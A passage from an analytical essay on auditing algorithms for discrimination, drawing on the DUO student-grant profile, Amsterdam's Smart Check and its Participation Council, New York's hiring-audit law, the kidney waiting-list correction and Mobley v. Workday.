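| What counts as harm | How many times as often it happened to students with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| A high-risk score | 2.0 |
| A home visit | 6.2 |
| A home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |
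| A finding of misuse | about 22 |

The first three ratios come from Algorithm Audit and use students of Dutch origin as the comparison. The last is calculated from Algorithm Audit's totals and compares the group with everyone else.

That last ratio could be evidence of discrimination or of fraud, depending on whether DUO's findings were correct. The same totals imply that DUO found misuse in 60 per cent of its visits to students with a non-European background (about 1,070 of 1,780) and in 17 per cent of its visits to everyone else (170 of 1,030). Someone who accepted these findings could conclude that employees had good reason to visit the first group more often. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases mostly to excessive checking, but extra checks don't explain why DUO found misuse in a larger share of its visits to that group.

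Perhaps more of these students misused the grant, or employees picked the stronger cases. Inspectors may also have accepted weaker evidence against them. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that DUO did not need hard proof, a few conversations with neighbours could be enough, and students who went to court won one case in four. DUO had also visited some students at random in 2014 and 2017, but too few to compare the groups. As with the hospital that used costs to measure illness, no calculation on the existing file can show whether the label is right, so the auditor has to find out how inspectors reached their findings.

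### Lessons from civil-rights testers

Social scientists faced similar choices long before anyone audited an algorithm. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the audit study to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers measured discrimination together. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion. Residents surveyed their own communities, and some groups met the businesses they had studied to discuss the results.

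In the 1970s the US housing department paid for large studies with matched testers. A Black tester and a white tester with similar ages, manners and background stories asked about the same home. If the agent treated them differently, race was the likely reason. These studies documented discrimination across the country and influenced federal policy. Researchers later replaced most testers with fictitious letters and CVs, which are cheaper and easier to control. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four CVs each, and employers called back far fewer of the applicants with typically Black names than of those with typically white names.

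Vecchione and colleagues advise people who audit algorithms to look beyond a single decision. Of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination happens after the invitation to interview. Similarly, most of the disparity at DUO arose in its employees' work after the algorithm had finished.

Changing only an applicant's race is a good test for disparate treatment, but many algorithms have no input for race. For these algorithms, auditors usually compare results for real groups, and those results depend on who is in the data. The auditing firm ORCAA reported finding no bias in an assessment tool made by the hiring company HireVue, but it gave no details of the dataset, so a reader cannot tell whether the result would hold for other applicants.

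Auditors should also consider what kind of evidence people can act on. Many recent studies send each employer only one CV and compare averages, which can reveal discrimination in a labour market but cannot identify an employer responsible for it. An audit of one algorithm, by contrast, examines a named system. Vecchione and colleagues recommend combining the audit's statistics with accounts from people the system has affected, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

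The last lesson is to work with the affected communities, which researchers did less as their methods became more technical. Twitter had tested its image-cropping program for bias internally before users noticed that it kept cropping previews to white faces. Public complaints can point to a problem that investigators do not find. When a businessman wrote that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple.

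### Race as a fixed attribute

Changing only an applicant's race and sex exposed the bias at St George's, but DUO's formula would have passed the same test because two students with the same inputs always got the same score. An auditor who compared only students with the same education, age, distance and adjustment would therefore find no disparity, although the formula rated one group high risk twice as often as the other.

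*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) explains why changing a person's race while holding everything else fixed can make for a misleading comparison. It argues that fairness research tends to treat race as a fixed attribute of an individual, even though institutions and social relations produce racial categories and the inequality that goes with them. If schools, landlords and employers treat people differently by race, then a person's education, address and work history are partly results of race, and holding them fixed removes some of what the auditor wanted to measure. Vecchione and colleagues cite a similar argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that ticking a different box on a form does not capture what it means to be Black or to be a woman.

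Hanna and colleagues also stress that race has several dimensions, such as how people describe themselves and how others see them, and that these can conflict. Under the DUO audit's definition, a student born in Singapore to two Dutch parents has a non-European background, while a student with a Turkish surname whose parents were both born in Rotterdam is Dutch. An investigator who classified students by surname would reverse these labels. Country of birth is therefore a poor measure for detecting prejudice against names, though it may be better for studying how recent migration affects where families live.

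Not every gap between groups is discrimination. Weerts describes an imaginary employer that selects 60 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women. Among applicants with long experience, it selects 80 per cent of each. Among those with little experience, it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Experience explains most of the overall gap, but it justifies that part only if the job needs that much experience. European law requires the employer to show that the criterion is suitable and necessary. An auditor can report the gap with and without controlling for a factor such as experience, and give the reason for using the control. If the data protection authority was right that DUO's education factor had no objective basis, DUO could not have given a good reason for using it.

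### Weerts's interviews and the Institute's advice

Weerts also interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. All of them compared selection rates between groups, and error rates where they could. None used debiasing techniques, and several were reluctant to because they preferred to look for and address the cause of a disparity. The interviewees found it especially hard to judge whether a disparity was proportionate to the system's purpose. Several said organisations should not leave this judgment to developers, but felt that organisations sometimes left too much of it to them. Some could not get data on origin, and some worked for organisations that avoided testing for fear of harming their reputation.

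No difficulties with choosing a comparison population came up in the interviews, although Weerts thinks the choice needs great care. This may be because the choice is usually easy or, as the error in the DUO audit suggests, because people make it without noticing.

Weerts concludes that fairness measures overlap with the legal test for indirect discrimination but cannot replace it. Dutch law has no numerical threshold, and the American four-fifths rule does not apply. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens turned her findings into practical advice in *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), which recommends a team with at least a legal expert, an expert in the field concerned and a data scientist. The team should describe the harm in plain language before choosing a statistic. An organisation that cannot remove an unjustified disparity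 may not use the algorithm.

The Institute also advises leaving a variable out when the statistics are too uncertain to judge it. This is a cautious rule for fraud checks but could do harm elsewhere. Weerts gives the example of a heart disease model, which may work less well for women if its developers leave out diabetes during pregnancy.

The advice gives the critics some official support, but it is not evidence that mixed teams find more discrimination. Fourteen interviews can show what practitioners struggle with, but neither Weerts nor the Institute compared the results of different teams. The list of team members also includes no historian or sociologist. The Institute may expect the expert in the field to supply the historical and social knowledge, but DUO's investigators were also experts in their field, which suggests that such expertise may not be enough.

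### Objections to relying on judgment

The DUO case complicates the argument that auditors should rely more on experience, because experience produced the risk profile. The signs from 2010 also suggest that somebody knew enough to suspect a problem 13 years before DUO stopped using the profile. Totals from a statistics office finally established how large the disparity was. Knowing about migration and schooling helped people explain the numbers, but it had not protected any students before the numbers were available.

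Software can also find suspicious patterns without such knowledge. Holstege and colleagues gave a clustering program the profile's three main inputs and its high-risk ratings, but no data on students' origins. The program picked out a group of 35,042 students, mostly in vocational education and often living near their parents, half of whom the profile had rated high risk. An estimated 41 per cent of the group had a non-European background, compared with 10 and 17 per cent in the other two groups. But the profile scored students on those same inputs, so the program largely rediscovered the scoring formula. Someone still had to suspect that "vocational students who live near their parents" might describe the children of migrants. Holstege and colleagues offer the tool only as a starting point for human experts.

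A more general objection is that people who know a society well still disagree about it. Weerts gives the example of treating cash use as a sign of fraud, which some people think is proportionate and others think is too weakly linked to fraud to justify the risk of discrimination. Auditors can also disagree about historical explanations. One may blame schools for the number of migrants' children in vocational education, while another blames low family income. But a statistical test does not avoid the dispute, because auditors already take a side when they decide whether to control for education.

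That reply shows that judgment is unavoidable, but judgment can still be unreliable. Two people who read the same interviews may reach different conclusions, which would not happen if they applied the same formula to the same file. Auditors can reduce this problem by writing down their choices in advance and reporting the result under each reasonable alternative. For DUO in 2014, every measure of harm in the table points in the same direction, and only the success rate of visits points in the other. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether inspectors applied the same standard of proof to everyone, which further research could investigate.

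Another way to avoid these disputes is not to profile people at all. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch state commission on racism recommended replacing data-driven profiling with random checks or checks on everyone. Neither requires a theory about who is suspicious. But if a profile does predict fraud, random checks will disturb more honest people for each case they uncover.

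The best argument for a fixed numerical test is that it leaves an organisation less room to make excuses for a bad result. DUO went for years without evaluating its checks. A rule requiring it to compare visit rates by origin every year would probably have exposed the problem early, even with imperfect groups, because a ratio of 6 is hard to dismiss.

Organisations can also dispute how a disparity is measured. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition software, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. Amazon objected that the testers had used the software's default confidence setting of 80 per cent instead of the 99 per cent it recommended for police work. To decide which setting made for a fair test, an auditor would have to know which one police officers use. A fixed threshold for disparity is therefore more useful for making an organisation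 explain a result above it than for clearing an organisation whose result is below it.

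## Whether diverse membership improves an audit

An auditor can study a group's history without belonging to it, but critics also want audit teams to have diverse members. They often give three reasons without distinguishing them. People with different experience may notice different harms. Different people may also make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a team combines its judgments. And people who have to live with a system may have a right to a say in it.

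These reasons need different evidence. A researcher could test whether mixed teams notice more by planting known faults in a system, randomly assigning people to mixed or uniform teams, and counting the real faults and false alarms each team reports. Testing whether errors cancel would require measuring how often members make the same mistakes and whether their combined judgment is more accurate. Neither test would settle whether people have a right to a say. That claim rests on a moral argument, just as citizens' right to vote doesn't depend on how well they judge policy. Evidence can still show whether a panel's objections ever changed anything.

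An audit team can report any harm that at least one member notices, so a second auditor helps by finding harms the first missed. Suppose a system has ten faults and each of two auditors would find six. The second adds nothing if both would find the same six, but if their findings are independent, together they will find between eight and nine on average. The team also reports both auditors' false alarms, so someone still has to check the findings.

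### An experiment with 400 engineers

Kuhlman and colleagues argued in 2020 that a more diverse computing profession would catch more bias. Of the 57 fairness experiments they counted in papers from two 2019 conferences, 44 concerned race or gender. Yet in a 2018 survey of 169 North American universities with doctoral programmes in computing, 78 per cent of computer science students were men, 2.0 per cent were Black and 1.7 per cent were Latino. Almost two thirds of the students came from abroad, which partly explains the last two figures. This mismatch does not show that different researchers would have found different things.

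In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested a version of the idea. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's performance in maths from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers came from a university bootcamp and the rest were freelancers. Each algorithm then scored 20,000 new people, for 8.2 million predictions in all. The data came from an international survey in which everyone had taken a standardised test, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score instead of a manager's opinion.

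The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received representative training data. The other three received a biased sample, which *Biased Programmers or Biased Data* (2020), a conference abstract of the same experiment, describes as people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Of these three, one got no further help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples. The researchers also varied the engineers' incentives and had the algorithms score pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

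Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less variable, but had little effect on bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

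Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. This counts against the idea that an engineer's identity alone leads to a fairer model. The result is much weaker evidence about Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5 per cent of the sample, or some 20 people across four conditions.

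Errors did follow demographic lines, however. Two men's algorithms tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions helped less than averaging a man's with a woman's. If two engineers each have a typical random error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

typical error of the average = σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

If two engineers' predictions each have a typical error of 10 points, their average has a typical error of 9.5 points when the correlation between their errors is 0.8, and 8.4 points when it is 0.4. But if both engineers also underestimate women by 5 points, so will their average. A mixed team whose errors are less correlated can therefore be more accurate and still be just as biased.

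These two results are easy to confuse. VentureBeat misinterpreted the findings and had to correct the headline and text of its report on the experiment. According to the corrected version, engineers were about equally biased as individuals, but men were more likely to repeat one another's errors.

The engineers were building models, which is a different task from looking for harm in someone else's. Audit teams also tend to discuss a case until they agree, so if one confident member persuades the others, they will all make that member's mistakes. Teams would keep more of the benefit of averaging if members wrote down their judgments separately before meeting.

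### Who notices what

In the largest comparison of insiders and outsiders, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), people judged conversations in which a tester had tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. Members of that group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

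The two sets of raters also seemed to object to different things. Members of the group more often marked indirect references and "positive" stereotypes as violations, while outsiders more often marked responses in which the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark.

Nobody had an independent record of which conversations were harmful, so the higher rate does not prove that members were more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members' judgments deserve priority because the remarks are about them. That may be right, but it is an argument about who is entitled to decide rather than about accuracy. With insults, those judgments may be the only evidence available, whereas other facts can often show whether a decision about a loan or a benefit was wrong.

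In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) compared how 27 pairs of software students ranked 24 proposed features for a bank's loan system. Eight features promoted fair treatment, eight risked discrimination (such as extra scrutiny for applicants from poor neighbourhoods) and eight were neutral.

| Average per pair | At least one LGBTQ member (13 pairs) | Both heterosexual (14 pairs) |
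|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features given top priority or fair ones rejected, out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The mixed pairs were better at rejecting risky features but worse at promoting fair ones, and the two kinds of pair made almost the same number of outright mistakes. The sample was too small for significance tests. Magalhães and colleagues chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after seeing the students' demographic forms, because that split gave them two groups of similar size. These figures do not fully support the claim in the paper's title.

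Workshops produce richer findings but usually have no comparison group. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) describe a 90-minute session in which 16 queer AI specialists examined four imaginary systems. One group examined an automatic filter for sexually explicit images and thought the most important decision was how to define "sexually explicit", because a definition that treats queer bodies as inherently sexual would remove drag performers' pictures however accurate the filter was. Another group worried that a chatbot funded by advertising might show conversion therapy to users who had confided in it. A conventional test of error rates could miss both problems, but Pranav and colleagues did not run one for comparison, and they acknowledge that they cannot show their approach finds harms that technical audits miss. Their worksheets may also have steered the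 groups towards similar answers.

History offers some support for the idea that diverse membership improves an audit. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that social media companies first relied on their own employees to recognise harmful content, and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. But those employees differed from users in many ways besides identity, including being paid by the companies, so a lack of diversity may not fully explain the underestimates.

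Users have blind spots too. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) found that participants in workshops on search engines raised harms that would be hard to anticipate with technical tests, but that they also looked for some kinds of error and overlooked others out of habit. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) notes that user-centered audits focus on harms that people feel and report. A student whom DUO visited at home knew how the visit felt, but could not have known how unequally the agency chose whom to visit.

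### Amsterdam's Participation Council

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others from outside government, examined the Smart Check screening model before the city used it. Pulitzer Center reports that officials first presented the model to the Council in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the 1970s, said members wanted to know whether it would be to their advantage. "Everyone was against it," she recalled.

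After two more meetings they still opposed it, but their comments had led the city to use fewer variables than planned and to drop some that could introduce bias, such as age. Nobody appears to have tested whether these changes made the model fairer.

In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all applicants was disproportionate. The city expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The model was also meant to detect serious errors of every kind, so the 3 per cent figure understates what it might have found. But whether those gains justified scoring every applicant was a political question that equalising the model's errors could not settle.

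The Council sent its letter two months before the city first tested the model for bias. Officials had approval from the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and carried on. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing councillors rather than consulting them.

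Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Van der Vliet said the risk of discrimination was one reason for their opposition, and the pilot's poor results did not surprise her.

The failure fits her warning but is weak evidence that the Council could see problems the engineers missed. Pulitzer Center does not report that any member predicted errors against women and Dutch nationals, and any failure would have seemed to confirm a general distrust. De Koning's explanation is also incomplete, because the Council made a specific argument about proportionality. Van der Vliet also said that members had always considered the existing process discriminatory, and the city's test of its caseworkers did find that their mistakes fell unevenly.

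The Council and other advocates also questioned the city's aims. They cared more about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Auditors who take a system's purpose as given would never raise that question. Four years later, the state commission on racism reached the same main conclusion as the Council, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

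### Choosing and paying members

An organisation that picks its own panel can pick people who will approve. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay, argues similarly that audit firms have a reason to choose measures that flatter the clients who hire them. De Koning made the opposite complaint about the Participation Council, that its members had already decided to refuse. Letting claimants' unions nominate members would guard against the organisation's bias but might strengthen the unions'. Choosing members by lot would guard against both biases.

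A panel also needs some protection from being abolished. Amsterdam's city council decided to repeal the ordinance behind the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision shows that an advisory panel can depend for its existence on the government it advises, though it is not evidence of a connection with Smart Check.

Even a fair lottery cannot make 15 people representative of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. If a tenth of recipients are disabled, for example, a random panel has a 21 per cent chance of including no disabled people. If 60 per cent oppose a system, a random panel will still have a majority in favour about one time in five. To find out what recipients want, a city would do better to survey several hundred of them. A panel's small size matters less for noticing harm, because one person who has been through a home visit can describe a problem that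 officials had not considered.

Participation can also be a burden. *Organization Matters* (2025) cites research in which managers often failed to recognise work such as bias audits, and staff from minority groups felt they were doing too much of it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the emotional effects. They asked 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom employers and others often look down on, to spend 45 minutes testing chatbots for prejudice against people like themselves. Participants' distress rose sharply (an effect size of 1.08, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large). They became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

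Many also found the work empowering. The experiment had no comparison group of outsiders, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from belonging to the group and how much from reading insults for 45 minutes. The researchers paid each participant $38, screened out people at risk of trauma beforehand, and offered a guided break afterwards. Paying members resolves the complaint about free labour but does not remove the strain. Members may also hesitate to criticise whoever pays them, which is a reason to fix the fee in advance and pay it whatever they conclude.

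### Identity and expertise

Belonging to a group does not guarantee that someone will recognise harm to it. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that helps ordinary users audit image generators. One user had thought mostly about gender bias until the exercise made them wary of bias against people from outside the United States, like themselves. Auditing skill also varies widely. Many of the 71 students in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) never managed to make a model fail, with or without an AI assistant. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that everyday users may rely on folk theories of how a system works and often disagree with one another.

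For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian culture. In one of their examples, a ChatGPT answer about Captain Cook left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. Someone has to know that history to notice the gap, and living in Hawai'i does not guarantee that knowledge. The educators wanted a tool that would trace the genealogy of a source, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian culture. Zhao and colleagues recommend deciding carefully who should take part, and designing tools for people with different levels of cultural and technical knowledge.

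Rotterdam took the opposite approach from Amsterdam and filled its Algoritmeadviesraad, or algorithm advisory council, with academic experts. Such a panel is better placed to check a bias test, but its members are unlikely to have had their own benefits investigated. A city could appoint both experts and non-experts, and choose the non-experts for their experience of the system being audited rather than for a broad category such as sex or ethnicity. Cowgill and colleagues' result does not count against choosing members this way, because they compared engineers by demographic group and none of the engineers was subject to the predictions.

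Even members who are well chosen and well paid are still only advisers. The ICLR essay argues that affected people need the power to reject a system as well as a part in designing it. Its case is theoretical, and none of the experiments above compared panels with and without this power. A veto for 15 unelected people would be hard to defend to the other residents who pay for benefits or depend on them. With a more modest power to delay, the Participation Council could have held up the pilot until the city published its bias tests of both the model and the caseworkers and explained why it thought the checks were proportionate.

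## Authority to require a remedy

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check but not stop it. The project ended only when an alderman made a political decision to end it. Critics therefore want audits backed by legal powers. There are five such powers, and a law can grant some without the others. Suppose an auditor suspects bias in a hiring model that recommends 50 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants.

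| Power | What it would mean for this employer |
|---|---|
| Access | It must let the auditor see the model, its data or its results |
| Publication | It must make the two rates public |
| Duty to respond | It must explain the gap, or say what it will change, by a deadline |
| Order to change or withdraw | It must repair the model or stop using it |
| Compensation | It must make good the loss to women whom the model wrongly rejected |

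An order to remedy a fault is hard to justify without access, because someone must first prove that the fault exists. Publishing the findings without ordering a remedy leaves the next step to others, such as applicants who go elsewhere or lawyers who sue.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 relies almost entirely on publication. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment about applicants or candidates for promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year and compared selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary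 of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to fix a bias that the audit finds. An employer could publish a selection ratio of 0.5 every year and still comply. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, but a different city agency handles those complaints. The vendor, which is often the only company able to change the model, has no duty to arrange an audit.

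The audit can also miss a lot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves auditors to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Employers can pool their data even if they hire for different jobs. The researchers who studied pymetrics criticise this practice because totals can hide a disparity in one job. An auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

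In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody outside these companies can tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software "substantially" assists its decisions. Two employers can use the same tool, and only one of them may have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that the employer is hiding something or that it has nothing to audit. Their sample came mainly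 from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

The audits that employers published look unusually favourable, with only nine of 386 selection ratios below four fifths. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below four fifths for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

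Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached the responsible department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

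The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so more employers may publish audits. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but it would not oblige anyone to act on them. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had responded to the law by no longer using such tools for jobs in New York. Whether its applicants benefited depends on how fairly its recruiters choose, and no law requires the company to measure that.

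### Correcting the kidney waiting list

American kidney patients got a much stronger remedy. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. In 1999 researchers adjusted the formula in a way that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) attributes the adjustment to studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine.

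The adjustment mattered because patients generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin regular dialysis, and people who have waited longer generally get kidneys sooner. Suppose the formula multiplies a Black patient's result by 1.16 and her unadjusted eGFR falls by three points a year. She would qualify when her unadjusted eGFR reached about 17.2 instead of 20, which takes another 11 months.

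The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for transplants in the United States, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The ban removed the bias from new calculations but did not restore the waiting time that patients on the list had already lost.

A second policy did that. Poff (2022) reports in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* that the committees drafting it had meant to make corrections voluntary, because they expected large hospitals to object to the work. Most commenters wanted a requirement, so that a patient's chances would not depend on whether their hospital had volunteered. The board approved the mandatory version in December 2022. It took effect on 5 January 2023, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Hospitals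 had until 3 January 2024 to comply, according to The Alliance, an organ donation body.

Each hospital had to review the old records of the Black candidates on its list. If a past test showed an eGFR of, for example, 22 with the race adjustment and 19 without it, the hospital had to ask the network to backdate the patient's waiting time to that test, even if the patient had joined the list later. Some committee members wanted to exclude patients who had qualified through dialysis, because doctors refer patients of every race too late. Others replied that an inflated eGFR could have caused the late referral, and the network included these patients.

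By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a correction, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's (2026) report on a study in JAMA Internal Medicine. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly in parallel with the rate for everyone else. During the study, 7,484 of these patients received a kidney, although many would have received one anyway.

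Kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list can move another down. Black patients made up 31 per cent of the candidates in the study. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for other patients. The study found no significant change for other patients, perhaps because the total number of transplants was growing.

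Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some of the rest had never had an early test because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed, and others had been tested but nobody could find the results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 received a correction and 104 lacked the necessary records. Nine had died. The network had chosen a moderate form of supervision, in which hospitals certify that they have finished their review but do not submit a list of the patients they judged ineligible. This let the policy start sooner but makes a careless review harder to detect.

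Patients regained waiting time under the correction but received no money. Some have sued for compensation, and *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024) mentions at least ten lawsuits against UNOS, the organisation that runs the transplant network.

The contrast with New York supports the critics' claim that authority matters, but the kidney case was also much easier to remedy. Everyone could see the biased term in the formula, one body controlled the waiting list, and hospitals could recalculate each patient's result. An employer can't simply restore what a rejected job applicant lost, the way lost waiting time can be restored to a kidney patient. An order is also not always necessary. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm that used costs to measure illness worked with the researchers on a better label without being ordered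 to.

### Mobley v. Workday

In most of the United States, someone who suspects a hiring model of discrimination has to sue. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley alleges that the software's recommendations discriminated against him by race, age and disability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, four other applicants over 40 joined him, saying they too had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview. Mobley also alleges historical bias. The law firm Proskauer quotes his claim that the software reflects employers' biases and "relies on biased training data".

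Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. Vendor liability matters for remedies because an employer that loses a case can stop using a model but often cannot repair it.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people must choose to join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that the central question was whether the system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40, and that evidence common to all of them could answer it. More than 15,000 people have since joined. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability.

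On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says the case concerns three features, which two companies built with different data and each customer configures for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective. If the judge agrees, those people would have to sue one by one, which few could afford. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

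Workday may be right that its features differ too much for one trial, as pymetrics' models did from job to job. But its point about missing evidence shows why access matters, because an applicant sees only a rejection email and cannot know whether a model produced a score. Courts can order a company to disclose records of such scores, and can order changes and compensation at the end of a case, so a lawsuit could offer three of the five powers and some publicity. It is also slow, and nearly four years after the case began, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

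Another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could give applicants access more directly. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) explains that the case tests whether a hiring score falls under the federal law on consumer reports. That law, written with credit reports in mind, lets people see what a reporting company holds about them and dispute mistakes.

### Federal and state law in December 2026

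The federal government used to bring some of these cases itself. In 2023, for example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, whose software had used an age cutoff to reject older applicants automatically. Most hiring models have no such rule, so a case against them usually depends on disparate impact.

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, told federal agencies to stop using the disparate impact doctrine as far as the law allows. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's rules and guidance on disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, are unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into discriminating by race. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate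 Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the Office's view that unequal results should count only as evidence that may reveal intentional discrimination.

Lawyers disagree about how far the opinion reaches. The firm Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds every federal agency. Neither treats it as a court ruling. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state claims remain available. In practice, people who did not know a model had scored them lose a public agency that could investigate on their behalf.

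States have filled part of the gap:

- **Connecticut.** Since 1 October 2026, employers have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI. The rule settles who is responsible, but the applicant still has to discover and prove the discrimination.
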